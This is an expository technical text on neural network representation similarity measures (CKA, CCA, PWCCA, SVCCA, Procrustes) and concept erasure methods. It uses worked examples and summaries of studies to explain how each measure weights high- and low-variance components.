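Concept erasure methods aim to remove a particular property, such as a person's gender, from a representation. They choose which directions to remove by how useful each one is to a classifier instead of by its variance. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the main approaches.

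Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats a simple step. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, takes the classifier's weight vector $w$, and removes that direction from every input:

$$X \leftarrow X\left(I - \frac{ww^{\top}}{w^{\top}w}\right).$$

It then trains a new classifier on what is left and stops when new classifiers can no longer predict the property. LEACE takes only one step. It uses the covariance between the activations and the property to find the smallest edit to the representation after which no linear classifier can predict the property better than a constant guess. For a property with two values, such as positive and negative sentiment, removing one direction is enough.

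This is a severe sensitivity test because the edit removes all the linearly readable information about one property while leaving nearly everything else in place. A probe can confirm the loss. If the property depends on a low-variance direction, we expect CKA to stay near 1.

It is less clear that a good measure should give a large distance here, because the edited layer still supports every task that doesn't depend on the erased property. A measure that gave a large distance whenever any one of 768 directions was deleted would be almost as useless as one that flags every change. A small distance is an error only if the person using the score cares more about the erased property than about the others.

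The similarity measures also don't use labels. Suppose two principal components have the same variance, and a probe needs one of them but not the other. Linear CKA, mean CCA and Procrustes distance give the same distance whichever one we delete. They can detect lost information only when the loss also changes something they compute, such as the amount of variance or the number of directions. A measure may therefore do well on a deletion test in one layer because the useful directions happen to have high variance there, and do badly in another layer where they don't.

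Targeted deletion needs a control that removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If CKA falls from 1 to 0.95 both when we erase sentiment and when we erase a random subspace of the same size, the fall reflects the size of the deletion. Amnesic probing, which erases a property from a network to see whether the network's behavior changes, uses the same control to check that any effect is specific to the property.

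A random subspace of equal size may not be a sufficient control, because the erased directions can carry much more or less variance than random ones. In a case study of a video model, Jin and colleagues therefore included random subspaces matched for variance as well as ordinary random ones. For a similarity measure, the ordinary control shows whether the targeted deletion changes the score more than an arbitrary one does, and the matched control shows whether variance explains the difference. For a measure like CKA, variance should explain most of it.

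Even the number of directions in a deletion is less definite than it appears. Jin and colleagues prove this with a representation of two neurons,

$$X_a = (S + aN,\; N),$$

where $S$ and $N$ are independent random signals and the label is the sign of $S$. For every value of $a$, the same information is present, and a linear classifier can recover $S$ by subtracting $a$ times the second neuron from the first. If $a = 0$, removing the classifier's direction removes $S$ completely. If $a \neq 0$, the classifier's direction is $(1, -a)$, and the direction that remains after its removal contains $aS + (1 + a^2)N$, which still has some of $S$ in it. INLP then needs a second step, which leaves nothing of the representation. For $a = 1$, the best linear predictor still explains about 13% of the label's variance after the first step, down from 64% before it.

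The effect also appeared in the video model. Jin and colleagues erased the directions that show whether a hand is touching an object and measured success by the AUROC of a new classifier (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUROC started at 0.822 and averaged 0.665 after ten erasures. When they first stretched the activation space in a way that a linear classifier could undo, the AUROC started at the same value but averaged 0.776 after ten erasures.

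Principal components also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations. If we multiply one neuron's activations by 100, a linear probe can still recover the same information, but that neuron will dominate the first component and the order of deletion will change. The figure "97% of components" therefore depends on the coordinates that training produced. A sensitivity test is easier to interpret if it reports the number of directions deleted, the variance removed and the remaining probe accuracy.

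An erasure can also fail because there is too little data. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions, only one of which carried the label, Jin and colleagues estimated the direction between the two classes and removed it. When they estimated it from 100 examples, a classifier trained on new data still scored 0.881. With 8,000 examples, it scored 0.572. If a similarity score barely changes after an erasure like the first, that may be because most of the information is still there.

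### High CKA after concept erasure

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measured CKA before and after concept erasure on four datasets. They mainly wanted to develop a better erasure method, but their results for existing methods also work as a sensitivity test.

The Waterbirds dataset contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to identify the type of bird, and the property to erase is the background. In the training images, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, while in the test images each type appears equally often on both. The Jigsaw dataset contains online comments. The task is to identify toxic comments, and the property to erase is whether a comment mentions certain gender or sexual identities.

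Pont and Garth took representations of the bird images from a pretrained image classifier (ResNet-50) and of the comments from BERT, and reduced both to their 128 largest principal components. They then erased the property, trained new linear probes for the task and for the property, and computed CKA between the original and edited representations of the test examples. They reported overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which for Waterbirds is the task probe's lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background.

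The table gives results for the erasure methods INLP, LEACE, RLACE and LEOPARD. The first row shows the published leakage scores converted to balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for each value of the property, so guessing gives 50%.

| | Waterbirds | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy on the erased property | from 90% to below 55% | from 71% to below 55% |
| Worst-group accuracy on the task | from 56.5% to 13.7–27.9% | from 53.3% to 52.6–55.6% |
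| Overall accuracy on the task | from 89.0% to 85.2–85.7% | from 71.6% to 65.8–67.6% |
| Linear CKA with the original | 0.85–0.86 | about 0.99 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell by at least half while CKA stayed above 0.85. Accuracy probably fell because each type of bird almost always appeared against the same kind of background in the training images. The directions that separate the backgrounds also help separate the birds, so erasing them removed some information about both.

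Overall accuracy, by contrast, fell by less than four points. It is a forgiving standard here, because a classifier that always answered "land bird" would score 78%, the share of land birds in the test images. A CKA of 0.85 seems reasonable or even low when judged by overall accuracy, but far too high when judged by worst-group accuracy. As with SST-2, whether CKA seems sensitive enough depends on the choice of functional standard.

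Worst-group accuracy on Jigsaw was just as poor before the erasure as after it, so CKA had no loss to detect there. Pont and Garth nevertheless present Jigsaw as another case in which CKA stays high while worst-group accuracy is poor. The other rows give clearer evidence that CKA can miss a change. A linear probe could read the erased property fairly well before the erasure but hardly at all afterwards, and overall accuracy fell by four to six points, yet CKA stayed at about 0.99.

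The experiments don't include a seed threshold or a random-subspace control, so we can't tell directly whether the CKA of about 0.85 on Waterbirds would count as a detected change. But we can make a rough estimate for LEACE, which needs to remove only one direction for a property with two values. Removing one random direction out of 128 would typically leave CKA above 0.99. The Waterbirds value is well below that, which suggests that the background occupied a high-variance direction and that CKA was sensitive to its removal. On Jigsaw, CKA after the erasure was about as high as we would expect after a random deletion. The reduction to 128 components may also have improved CKA's results, because it removed the low-variance directions, to which CKA is least sensitive, before the test.

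CKA also ranked edits in an order that didn't match their effects on the task. Pont and Garth's own erasure method reduced CKA to 0.62 on Waterbirds, but raised worst-group accuracy to 71.2% and overall accuracy to 89.7%. On Jigsaw, worst-group accuracy was almost identical after LEACE (52.59%) and a nonlinear method called Obliviator (52.56%), but CKA was about 0.99 for LEACE and 0.17 for Obliviator. Obliviator did remove more information, since a nonlinear probe could identify the erased property with a balanced accuracy of 61%, compared with 68% after LEACE. Overall task accuracy was also about three points lower after Obliviator, but both differences are small next to the gap in CKA.

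## Why CKA misses low-variance directions

In the deletion tests, removing low-variance principal components hardly changed CKA, while removing the highest-variance one changed it a great deal. This is because CKA weights each component by the square of its variance. A component with ten times the variance of another counts a hundred times as much, regardless of the information either carries.

### What each measure returns after a deletion

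Kornblith and colleagues wrote linear CKA in a form that shows this weighting. Let $u_i$ be the $i$-th column of $U$ in the singular value decomposition of $X$, and let $\lambda_i = \sigma_i^2$ stand for the variance of component $i$. If $t_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the same quantities for $Y$, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i\, \mu_j\, (u_i^{\top} t_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}}.$$

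The squared dot product measures how well component $i$ of one representation matches component $j$ of the other, and the two variances determine how much that match counts. If we drop the variances and divide by the number of components instead, we get the average squared canonical correlation, so CKA is related to CCA but weights each match by variance.

Now let $Y$ be a copy of $X$ that keeps only the components in a set $K$. Each kept component matches itself perfectly and has a dot product of zero with all the others, so the double sum shrinks to $\sum_{i \in K} \lambda_i^2$. The deleted components also disappear from the second factor of the denominator, which leaves

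$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in K}\lambda_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in K}\lambda_i^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in K}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}}.$$

For Procrustes it is convenient to use a similarity $r$ instead of a distance:

$$r = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\lVert Y\rVert_F}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{Proc}} = 2 - 2r \ \text{ for normalized matrices.}$$

After the deletion, the nonzero singular values of $X^{\top}Y$ are the variances $\lambda_i$ of the kept components. The nuclear norm adds them up without squaring them, so

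$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in K}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}},$$

which is the square root of the share of variance that remains. Mean CCA, averaged over the full width $p$ of the original layer, is the share of components that remain, $|K|/p$.

CKA, Procrustes distance and mean CCA therefore weight a component by $\sigma_i^4$, $\sigma_i^2$ and 1, respectively. PWCCA falls between Procrustes distance and mean CCA, with weights roughly proportional to $\sigma_i$ if we take the original layer's principal components as the canonical directions and each component involves about as many neurons as any other. On BERT's last layer, PWCCA detected the deletions first, Procrustes distance second and CKA last. This is the order we would expect from these weights, although the detection thresholds also affected the result.

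### An example with five components

For example, a layer might have five principal components with variances 10, 5, 1, 1 and 1. The inputs' positions along these components are independent and normally distributed, and an input's label is positive if its positions along the last three components add up to more than zero. A linear probe can predict this label perfectly from the whole layer, but no better than chance from the first two components.

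The squared variances sum to $100 + 25 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 128$. Deleting the last three components leaves 125, so CKA is $\sqrt{125/128} = 0.988$. The remaining components have 15/18 of the variance, which gives a Procrustes similarity of $\sqrt{15/18} = 0.913$. Two of the five components remain, so the mean CCA is $2/5 = 0.4$. The table shows this deletion and three others.

| Components deleted | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity | Mean CCA | Probe accuracy |
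|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 0.996 | 0.972 | 0.8 | 80% |
| Third to fifth | 0.988 | 0.913 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Second to fifth | 0.884 | 0.745 | 0.2 | 50% |
| First | 0.468 | 0.667 | 0.8 | 100% |

Using CKA to choose the less damaging of two edits can give the wrong answer. Deleting the last three components reduces the probe to chance accuracy but lowers CKA by only about 0.01, whereas deleting the first component doesn't affect the probe but lowers CKA to 0.47.

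Procrustes similarity also ranks the two edits in the wrong order, with scores of 0.913 and 0.667, though the gap is smaller. Mean CCA ranks them correctly, but only because one edit deletes three components and the other deletes one. It gives a score of 0.8 both for deleting the fifth component, which lowers the probe's accuracy by 20 points, and for deleting the first, which doesn't lower it at all.

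CKA and the probe disagree because the probe can multiply a direction by any weight, while CKA uses the variances as they are. The probe can therefore read a component with a variance of 1 as easily as one with a variance of 10, as long as the signal is clean. If we stretched the last three components until their variances were also 10, a linear probe could still give exactly the same answers, but deleting those components would now reduce CKA to 0.54, since only 125 of the new total of 425 would remain.

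### How the spectrum sets the size of the blind spot

CKA misses more of the variance in layers with many small components. Suppose one component has a variance of 1,000 and a thousand others have a variance of 1 each. Deleting the thousand small components removes half of the total variance. Procrustes similarity falls to 0.71 and mean CCA to 0.001, but CKA stays at 0.9995 because it depends on squared variances, which add up to a million for the large component and only a thousand for the rest.

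Even a CKA this close to 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a high Procrustes similarity, and the more directions a layer has, the further apart the two scores can be. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) searched for artificial datasets that would give chosen combinations of the two scores when compared with one set of brain recordings. They found that a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA could come with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

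That relation also depends on the variances, and Cloos and colleagues claim it only for the dataset they tested. If one component accounts for 10% of the variance and 900 others share the rest equally, deleting the first leaves a Procrustes similarity of 0.95 but a CKA of only 0.29. CKA is therefore less sensitive than Procrustes to losing small components and more sensitive to losing large ones.

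A layer's spectrum also changes with the inputs. Raju measured it for DINOv2, a family of pretrained image encoders, on small photographs of animals and vehicles (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and on satellite images (EuroSAT). The largest component held 4.5% of the variance on the photographs and 20.6% on the satellite images. The participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which roughly counts the directions that carry substantial variance, was 99.0 for the photographs and 16.1 for the satellite images.

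These figures let us estimate how much the largest component matters to CKA. Its share of $\sum_i \lambda_i^2$ equals the square of its share of the variance times the participation ratio, which is about 20% for the photographs and 68% for the satellite images. Deleting that component would lower CKA to about 0.89 for the photographs and 0.56 for the satellite images. These estimates are rough because the figures are averages over several models. The same encoders would thus appear robust or fragile to the same kind of edit depending on the images.

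### Checking the formulas against published scores

We can check the algebra against the experiment in which Raju deleted the largest components first. The $i$-th singular value was proportional to $1/i$, so the $i$-th component's weight in CKA is proportional to $1/i^4$. The table compares the reported scores with predictions computed for an infinitely long spectrum.

| Largest components removed | CKA predicted | CKA reported | Share of variance left | Procrustes reported |
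|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.273 | 0.392 | 0.389 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.240 | 0.238 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.173 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 0.108 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.058 | 0.055 |

The CKA formula fits to within 0.003, but the Procrustes scores match the share of variance left, not its square root, which would be 0.63 after one deletion. Raju probably used a version of Procrustes that allows one matrix to be rescaled as well as rotated. The smallest squared error between normalized matrices is then $1 - r^2$, and subtracting it from 1 gives $r^2$, the share of variance left. Raju's Procrustes scores are therefore the squares of the similarities in the five-component example, so the two sets aren't directly comparable.

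### Replacing a component with noise

Representations of the same inputs rarely differ because one simply lacks some of the other's directions. More often both vary in many directions and only some of these match. Cloos and colleagues worked out a simple version of this case. They kept every component of a dataset except one, component $k$, and replaced the inputs' positions along that component with random noise of the same variance. If there are enough inputs for chance correlations to be negligible,

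$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad r \approx 1 - \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

The formulas for replacement have no square roots because the noise still contributes to the size of the second matrix, whereas a deleted component doesn't. Replacement therefore lowers the scores more than deletion does. In the five-component example, replacing the first component with noise would lower CKA to 0.22, compared with 0.47 for deleting it. The weights are the same as for deletion, with the variance squared for CKA and unsquared for Procrustes. Cloos and colleagues tested both formulas on electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys, and the scores followed the predicted curves closely.

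They also examined a common variant called angular Procrustes, which converts $r$ to an angle and rescales it to run from 0 to 1:

$$1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(r).$$

The arccosine is very steep near 1, so a fall in $r$ from 1 to 0.99 lowers the angular score to 0.91. This conversion makes small losses much easier to notice, including when it is applied to CKA. But it preserves the order of the scores, so CKA would still rank the two edits in the five-component example incorrectly.

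In another experiment, Cloos and colleagues tested whether a dataset that scores as highly similar to another must contain the other's information. They adjusted random numbers step by step to raise their similarity to a set of monkey brain recordings, stopping when the score was close to 1. Along the way, they measured how well the artificial data could predict each principal component of the recordings, and how well a linear classifier could read a feature of the monkeys' task from the artificial data.

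With every measure, the artificial data matched the largest component first. The smaller components followed at moderate scores under angular Procrustes but only at much higher scores under CKA. In one set of recordings, monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA with these recordings was close to its maximum, a classifier was worse at telling color trials from motion trials in the artificial data than in the recordings.

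When Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variances, the components appeared at nearly the same scores as before. The variances alone were enough to predict when each component would be matched, which agrees well with the algebra. The experiment shows that a dataset can have a high CKA with another while lacking information that the other contains, but it doesn't show how often this happens with trained networks. As Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, the order in which the components appeared also depends partly on the optimization method.

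### Large components in trained networks

In language models, a few large components can account for most of the pattern in CKA. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) reports the average CKA between each layer and its neighbors in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2, computed from the activations at the last token of each input. For the smaller model on one instruction dataset, CKA fell sharply at layers 4 and 12 and stayed high elsewhere.

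To find out which directions caused the falls in CKA, Liu and colleagues used CCA to compare the largest one, three or ten components of each layer with those of the neighboring layers. The largest component barely changed from layer to layer, so it couldn't explain the falls. The match between the top three components followed the CKA curve closely, but the match between the top ten didn't. They concluded that the second and third components caused most of the changes in CKA.

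Across five datasets, the rank correlation between CKA and the match of the top three components was 0.88 to 0.94 for the larger model. For the smaller model, it was 0.86 to 0.95 on four datasets and 0.41 on the fifth, where using the top four components raised it to 0.79. The fourth component was added only after three had failed, so the exact number shouldn't carry much weight. In general, CKA tracked the top few components, as the formula predicts for models with spectra as skewed as these. A layer could therefore change in hundreds of low-variance directions without much effect on CKA.

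In image models, the large components often separate broad categories. If the test images show dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier will place the dogs near each other and far from the cars. Centering subtracts only the overall average, so differences between categories remain and usually make up much of the variance.

CKA can be close to 1 even when two networks agree on only half of their variance, if the other half is spread over many directions. Suppose the images come from ten categories, so that at most nine directions separate the category averages. Suppose also that half of the variance is split equally among these nine directions, and that the other half, which comes from differences between images of the same category, is split equally among 500 directions. With a very large number of images, two networks that agree completely on the categories but not at all on the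 differences within them have a CKA of 0.98 and a Procrustes similarity of about 0.5.

*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that this happens in practice, and that CKA on varied images measures shared competence at the task more than shared representation. The work won both tracks of a challenge at a 2026 workshop on comparing representations. In one track, according to Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, entrants had to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would have the lowest average CKA with each other. Varied images strengthen the category differences that the models agree on, so the winning entry restricted the images to a single broad category, dog breeds. Without the shared category signal, the scores reflected disagreements between architectures about individual images.

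*Dogs aren’t Cars* also reports that the lowest-capacity models had the highest CKA on varied images. It suggests that small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic features and rely on the category structure that every classifier needs. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of existing models can't rule out that other differences between small and large models caused the result.

Kornblith and colleagues had earlier computed CKA separately for the images in each of ten categories, using copies of one small convolutional network, and found values similar to those for all the images together. Differences between categories therefore don't always inflate the score. The two findings are compatible if networks with the same architecture also represent the images within a category similarly, while networks with different architectures are similar mainly in how they represent the categories.

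A CKA score dominated by the difference between dogs and cars is appropriate for testing whether two networks separate those categories, but misleading for testing whether they distinguish terriers from spaniels in the same way.

### Information outside the largest components

The algebra shows that CKA would miss information in small components, but not how often networks store useful information there. BERT is one example, since the probe lost accuracy as small components were removed. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports another in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

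They wrote 30 personas that differed in formality, expertise, emotion and subject area, and had each model hold 600 conversations of 15 turns. They then tried to identify the persona from the model's activations. One method was a linear probe. Another found the activations with the highest cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, and predicted the persona from the personas those activations belonged to.

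Sun and colleagues repeated the cosine method after reducing the activations to ten dimensions in two ways. The supervised projection kept the ten directions that mattered most to a linear probe, and the other kept the ten largest principal components. The table gives each method's AUROC.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, all dimensions | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
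| Cosine similarity, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine similarity, ten supervised dimensions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine similarity, ten principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The supervised projection unsurprisingly did best, since it used the persona labels and the principal components did not. Keeping only the ten largest components made the personas harder to identify than with the full activations in all three models, and even 50 components gave no improvement over the full activations. Much of the persona information must therefore lie outside the directions with the most variance.

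These results bear on CKA only indirectly. Sun and colleagues measured cosine similarity between individual inputs and didn't compute CKA between representations. They also put all neurons on the same scale before finding the principal components, so their components aren't exactly the ones CKA weights. But CKA's weighting would be justified if the directions with the most variance were also the most informative, and the experiment found that they aren't for personas.

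The failure doesn't occur on all data. On single sentences labeled with one of five levels of sentiment, the supervised projection changed the AUROC by between −0.063 and +0.013, and its advantage over the principal components largely disappeared. Sun and colleagues used five levels to match the five emotions in their personas, so the number of classes can't explain the difference in results. But the dialogues and sentences differed in other ways, and the researchers didn't identify which of these was responsible.

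### The case for ignoring small components

CKA's weighting has an advantage because small components are often noise. Kornblith and colleagues tested which directions are shared by two small image classifiers that differ only in their seed. They checked whether the first network's dot-product table stretched and turned the second network's principal directions in the same way as the second network's own table did. The two tables agreed on the largest directions, but the shared part of each layer was much smaller than the layer. The networks were trained to distinguish ten classes, and they shared about ten dimensions in the 64-neuron layer just before the class scores.

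A measure that gives all 64 dimensions equal weight would therefore show a large difference between two networks that have learned the same ten-way distinction. The five-component example shows how CKA avoids this. Suppose two networks agree on the components with variances 10 and 5, but their three small components are unrelated noise. With enough inputs, CKA is $125/128 = 0.977$, Procrustes similarity is 0.833 and mean CCA is about 0.4. The high CKA score is appropriate here, and CKA's greater weighting of high-variance components probably explains much of its stability across seeds.

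Recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex give some evidence that small components can be dispensable. When Cloos and colleagues removed the smallest ones, a classifier identified slightly more accurately which feature of the dots the animal was attending to.

There is also evidence that the large components of a language model can matter for what it does. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned chat models, then restored small groups of layers to their original weights and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for the layers that had the lowest CKA with their neighbors before fine-tuning. For the two LLaMA-2 chat models, the rank correlation between CKA and the error was between −0.81 and −0.90 on all five datasets. Low CKA therefore indicated functionally important layers in these models, even though a few components determined most of the CKA pattern. The correlation was weak or absent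 in the base version of LLaMA-2 (−0.31 to 0.15), so this relationship isn't a general property of CKA.

CKA gives nearly the same score whether the small components are noise or hold the label. In the five-component example, the two networks that differ only in noise score 0.977, and the copy that has lost the label scores 0.988, so no CKA threshold could accept the first pair and reject the second. A probe can distinguish the two cases because it uses labels.

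Changing the weights can't remove this problem, but it can shift the balance. Kornblith and colleagues describe a family of measures, based on a regularized form of CCA, in which a component with variance $\lambda_i$ has the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}.$$

When $\kappa = 0$, all components are weighted equally, as in CCA. As $\kappa$ grows, the measure approaches linear CKA. For intermediate values of $\kappa$, components with variances well above $\kappa$ get almost full weight, and those with variances well below it are weighted in proportion to their variance. When components are deleted, the score is the square root of the fraction of $\sum_i w_i^2$ that the remaining components contribute.

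In the five-component example, the similarity score at $\kappa = 0$ is 0.63 after deleting the three components that hold the label and 0.89 after deleting the first component. At $\kappa = 1$ the scores are almost equal, at 0.82 and 0.80, and for very large $\kappa$ they match CKA's scores of 0.99 and 0.47. So $\kappa$ determines which deletion counts as the larger change. Kornblith and colleagues considered the extra parameter a drawback for exploratory work, since choosing it by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the result depend on the number of inputs.

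## Why CCA overreacts to noise

CCA gives every direction of a representation equal weight, so many small random components can outweigh the few large ones that two networks share. CKA gives larger components more weight, so it tends to have the opposite problem of missing changes in the small ones.

### CCA as a comparison of whitened representations

The correlations in CCA don't depend on scale, and Morcos and colleagues write the computation in a form that shows what follows from this. It starts by whitening each representation, which means transforming it so that all its directions are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1:

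$$\tilde X = X C_X^{-1/2}, \qquad C_X = \tfrac{1}{n} X^{\top} X.$$

Whitening divides the inputs' positions along each principal component by that component's standard deviation. A component with a variance of 1 keeps its size, while one with a variance of 0.01 grows tenfold. The canonical correlations $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $\tfrac{1}{n}\tilde X^{\top}\tilde Y$.

For layers of equal width, CCA is equivalent to whitening both representations and then applying another similarity measure. The Procrustes similarity of the whitened representations equals the mean canonical correlation, and their linear CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation. *Provable Subspace Identification of Nonlinear Multi-view CCA* (2026) notes that whitening removes every linear distortion except rotation. *Provable Affine Identifiability of Nonlinear CCA under Latent Distributional Priors* (2025)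 proves that whitening both representations before applying CCA never changes the score.

Whitening can also remove real structure. In the translation encoders that Kornblith and colleagues studied, attention sublayers alternate with feed-forward sublayers, and each sublayer begins by rescaling its channels. After the rescaling, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, with each sublayer more similar to others of its own type. CCA gave identical scores before and after the rescaling, so it did not reveal this pattern, which was consistent across networks.

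### An example with shared signal and weak noise

Suppose two networks each have a layer with 100 directions. They share ten directions, each with a variance of 1. The other 90 directions in each network have a variance of 0.01 each and contain random noise unrelated to anything in the other network. The noise makes up 0.9 of the total variance of 10.9, or about 8%. With a very large number of inputs, ten canonical correlations equal 1 and the other 90 equal 0.

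| Measure | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | $10/100$ | 0.10 |
| PWCCA | $10/(10 + 90 \times 0.1)$ | about 0.53 |
| Procrustes similarity | $10/(10 + 90 \times 0.01)$ | 0.92 |
| Linear CKA | $10/(10 + 90 \times 0.01^2)$ | 0.999 |

(The PWCCA figure assumes that each direction is spread over about equally many neurons.)

Mean CCA gives this pair of networks the same score as a layer and a copy of it that has lost 90 of its 100 components. Yet a linear probe would do equally well on both networks for any task that depends on the ten shared directions.

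Mean CCA would still be 0.10 if the noise's variance were a millionth instead of a hundredth. If the variance were exactly zero, the 90 noise directions would vanish, CCA would average over the remaining ten, and the score would rise to 1. Mean CCA can therefore depend on whether a direction has zero variance or contains only rounding error.

Mean CCA also drops sharply when noise obscures low-variance directions that two representations share. Suppose we copy the first network's layer and add independent noise with variance 0.01 along each of its 100 directions. The correlation between the original and the copy is 0.995 along each high-variance direction but only 0.71 along each low-variance one. Mean CCA falls to 0.74, while CKA stays at 0.99.

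In the example, the noise accounts for 8% of the variance but gets 47% of PWCCA's weight. Networks trained from different seeds may resemble the first pair, which would help explain why PWCCA failed the seed test on BERT.

### Too few inputs

With too few inputs, CCA makes the opposite error and rates unrelated representations as similar. It can choose any weighted sum of neurons, so with many neurons and few inputs it finds sums that match by chance. For unrelated, normally distributed representations of widths $p \le q$, with $q$ smaller than the number of inputs $n$, the expected mean squared correlation is

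$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2\right] = \frac{q}{n-1}.$$

Two unrelated layers with 768 neurons each would score about 0.08 on 10,000 inputs and 0.77 on 1,000.

The next table shows the expected mean squared correlation for the two networks that share ten directions.

| Number of inputs | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.53 |
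| 101 | 1.00 |

Under CCA, the same two networks can appear almost unrelated or identical depending on how many inputs we use. CKA stays at about 0.999 throughout because the shared directions dominate it.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that the problem at the bottom of the table affects every measure that ignores invertible linear maps. Let $X$ and $Y$ be $n \times p$ matrices of rank $n$, which requires at least as many neurons as inputs. If a measure $s$ ignores invertible linear maps of its first argument, then for any third representation $Z$,

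$$s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).$$

The proof constructs a map that turns $X$ into $Y$. Since $X$ has $n$ independent rows, we can add $p-n$ more rows to make an invertible square matrix $X'$, and we can extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way. The matrix $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and satisfies $X'A = Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation give $XA = Y$. The measure is invariant to invertible linear maps, so it can't distinguish $X$ from $Y$. Centering reduces the highest possible rank to $n-1$, so this happens with one fewer neuron when the representations are centered.

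If the measure is invariant to such maps in both arguments, it gives every pair of these wide representations the same score, which is 1 for CCA. PWCCA isn't invariant to all linear maps, but it also gives every pair a score of 1, because it takes a weighted average of correlations that all equal 1.

Convolutional layers often have more activations than there are images to compare them on. A layer with 16 channels on a 32-by-32 grid produces 16,384 numbers per image, while the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Ding and colleagues report no PWCCA results for their image classifiers because they had fewer images than activations. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers have more neurons than there are training images, so a valid comparison could require more images than training did.

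Recording too few neurons causes a different error. Neuroscientists usually record only a small sample of the neurons in a brain region. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that this makes both CCA and CKA too low on average. The principal components of a small sample point in different directions from those of the whole population, which weakens their match with another representation. Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid this error by recording every neuron.

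### Three repairs and their costs

SVCCA removes low-variance components before it whitens the rest. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) recommend keeping enough of the largest components to explain 99% of the variance, because many low-variance directions are mostly noise. They compared two image classifiers trained from different seeds and ranked the directions in a 512-neuron layer by how well they matched. The network was almost as accurate using only the 25 best-matched directions as it was using all 512. Most directions in that layer were therefore dispensable, but the experiment doesn't show that variance identifies which ones, because it ranked directions by agreement between the networks.

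SVCCA's score depends heavily on the cutoff. In the example with ten shared directions, a 99% cutoff keeps 80 of the 90 noise directions and gives a score of 0.11, hardly better than mean CCA. A 90% cutoff keeps only the ten shared directions and gives a score of 1. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs on their convolutional networks, but SVCCA didn't show how the layers corresponded at any of them.

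SVCCA discards every direction below the cutoff, and a harmless rescaling can move a direction across it. Raghu and colleagues saw a mild case of this with batch normalization, which rescales a layer's channels. Such rescaling doesn't affect CCA, but the SVCCA similarity between the layers before and after batch normalization was slightly below 1 because the rescaling had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

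Raghu and colleagues also describe a case where CCA can't distinguish noise from useful directions without a variance cutoff. Representation $A$ has 50 directions. Representations $B$ and $C$ each contain those 50 and another 150, which are noise in $B$ and useful in $C$. CCA gives the same correlations for $A$ with $B$ as for $A$ with $C$. The cutoff reduces $B$ to 50 directions and leaves $C$ with 200, but only if the noise has low variance and the useful directions have high variance. Even then, only the number of directions kept differs. The average SVCCA score is 1 for both pairs because the formula divides by the number of directions in the smaller representation.

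PWCCA keeps every direction but gives the small ones less weight. Morcos and colleagues based it on how networks change during training. Many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing after the network's performance leveled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable while the 100 least settled kept drifting, so the researchers concluded that the drifting directions were probably noise.

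They then tested PWCCA on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 directions held a signal common to both representations, and the others held weaker, independent noise. As the share of signal directions fell, mean CCA underestimated the common structure. PWCCA remained largely stable, and SVCCA performed between the two. The test favors PWCCA because the noise was always weaker than the signal. With equally strong noise, PWCCA would give every direction about the same weight and behave like mean CCA.

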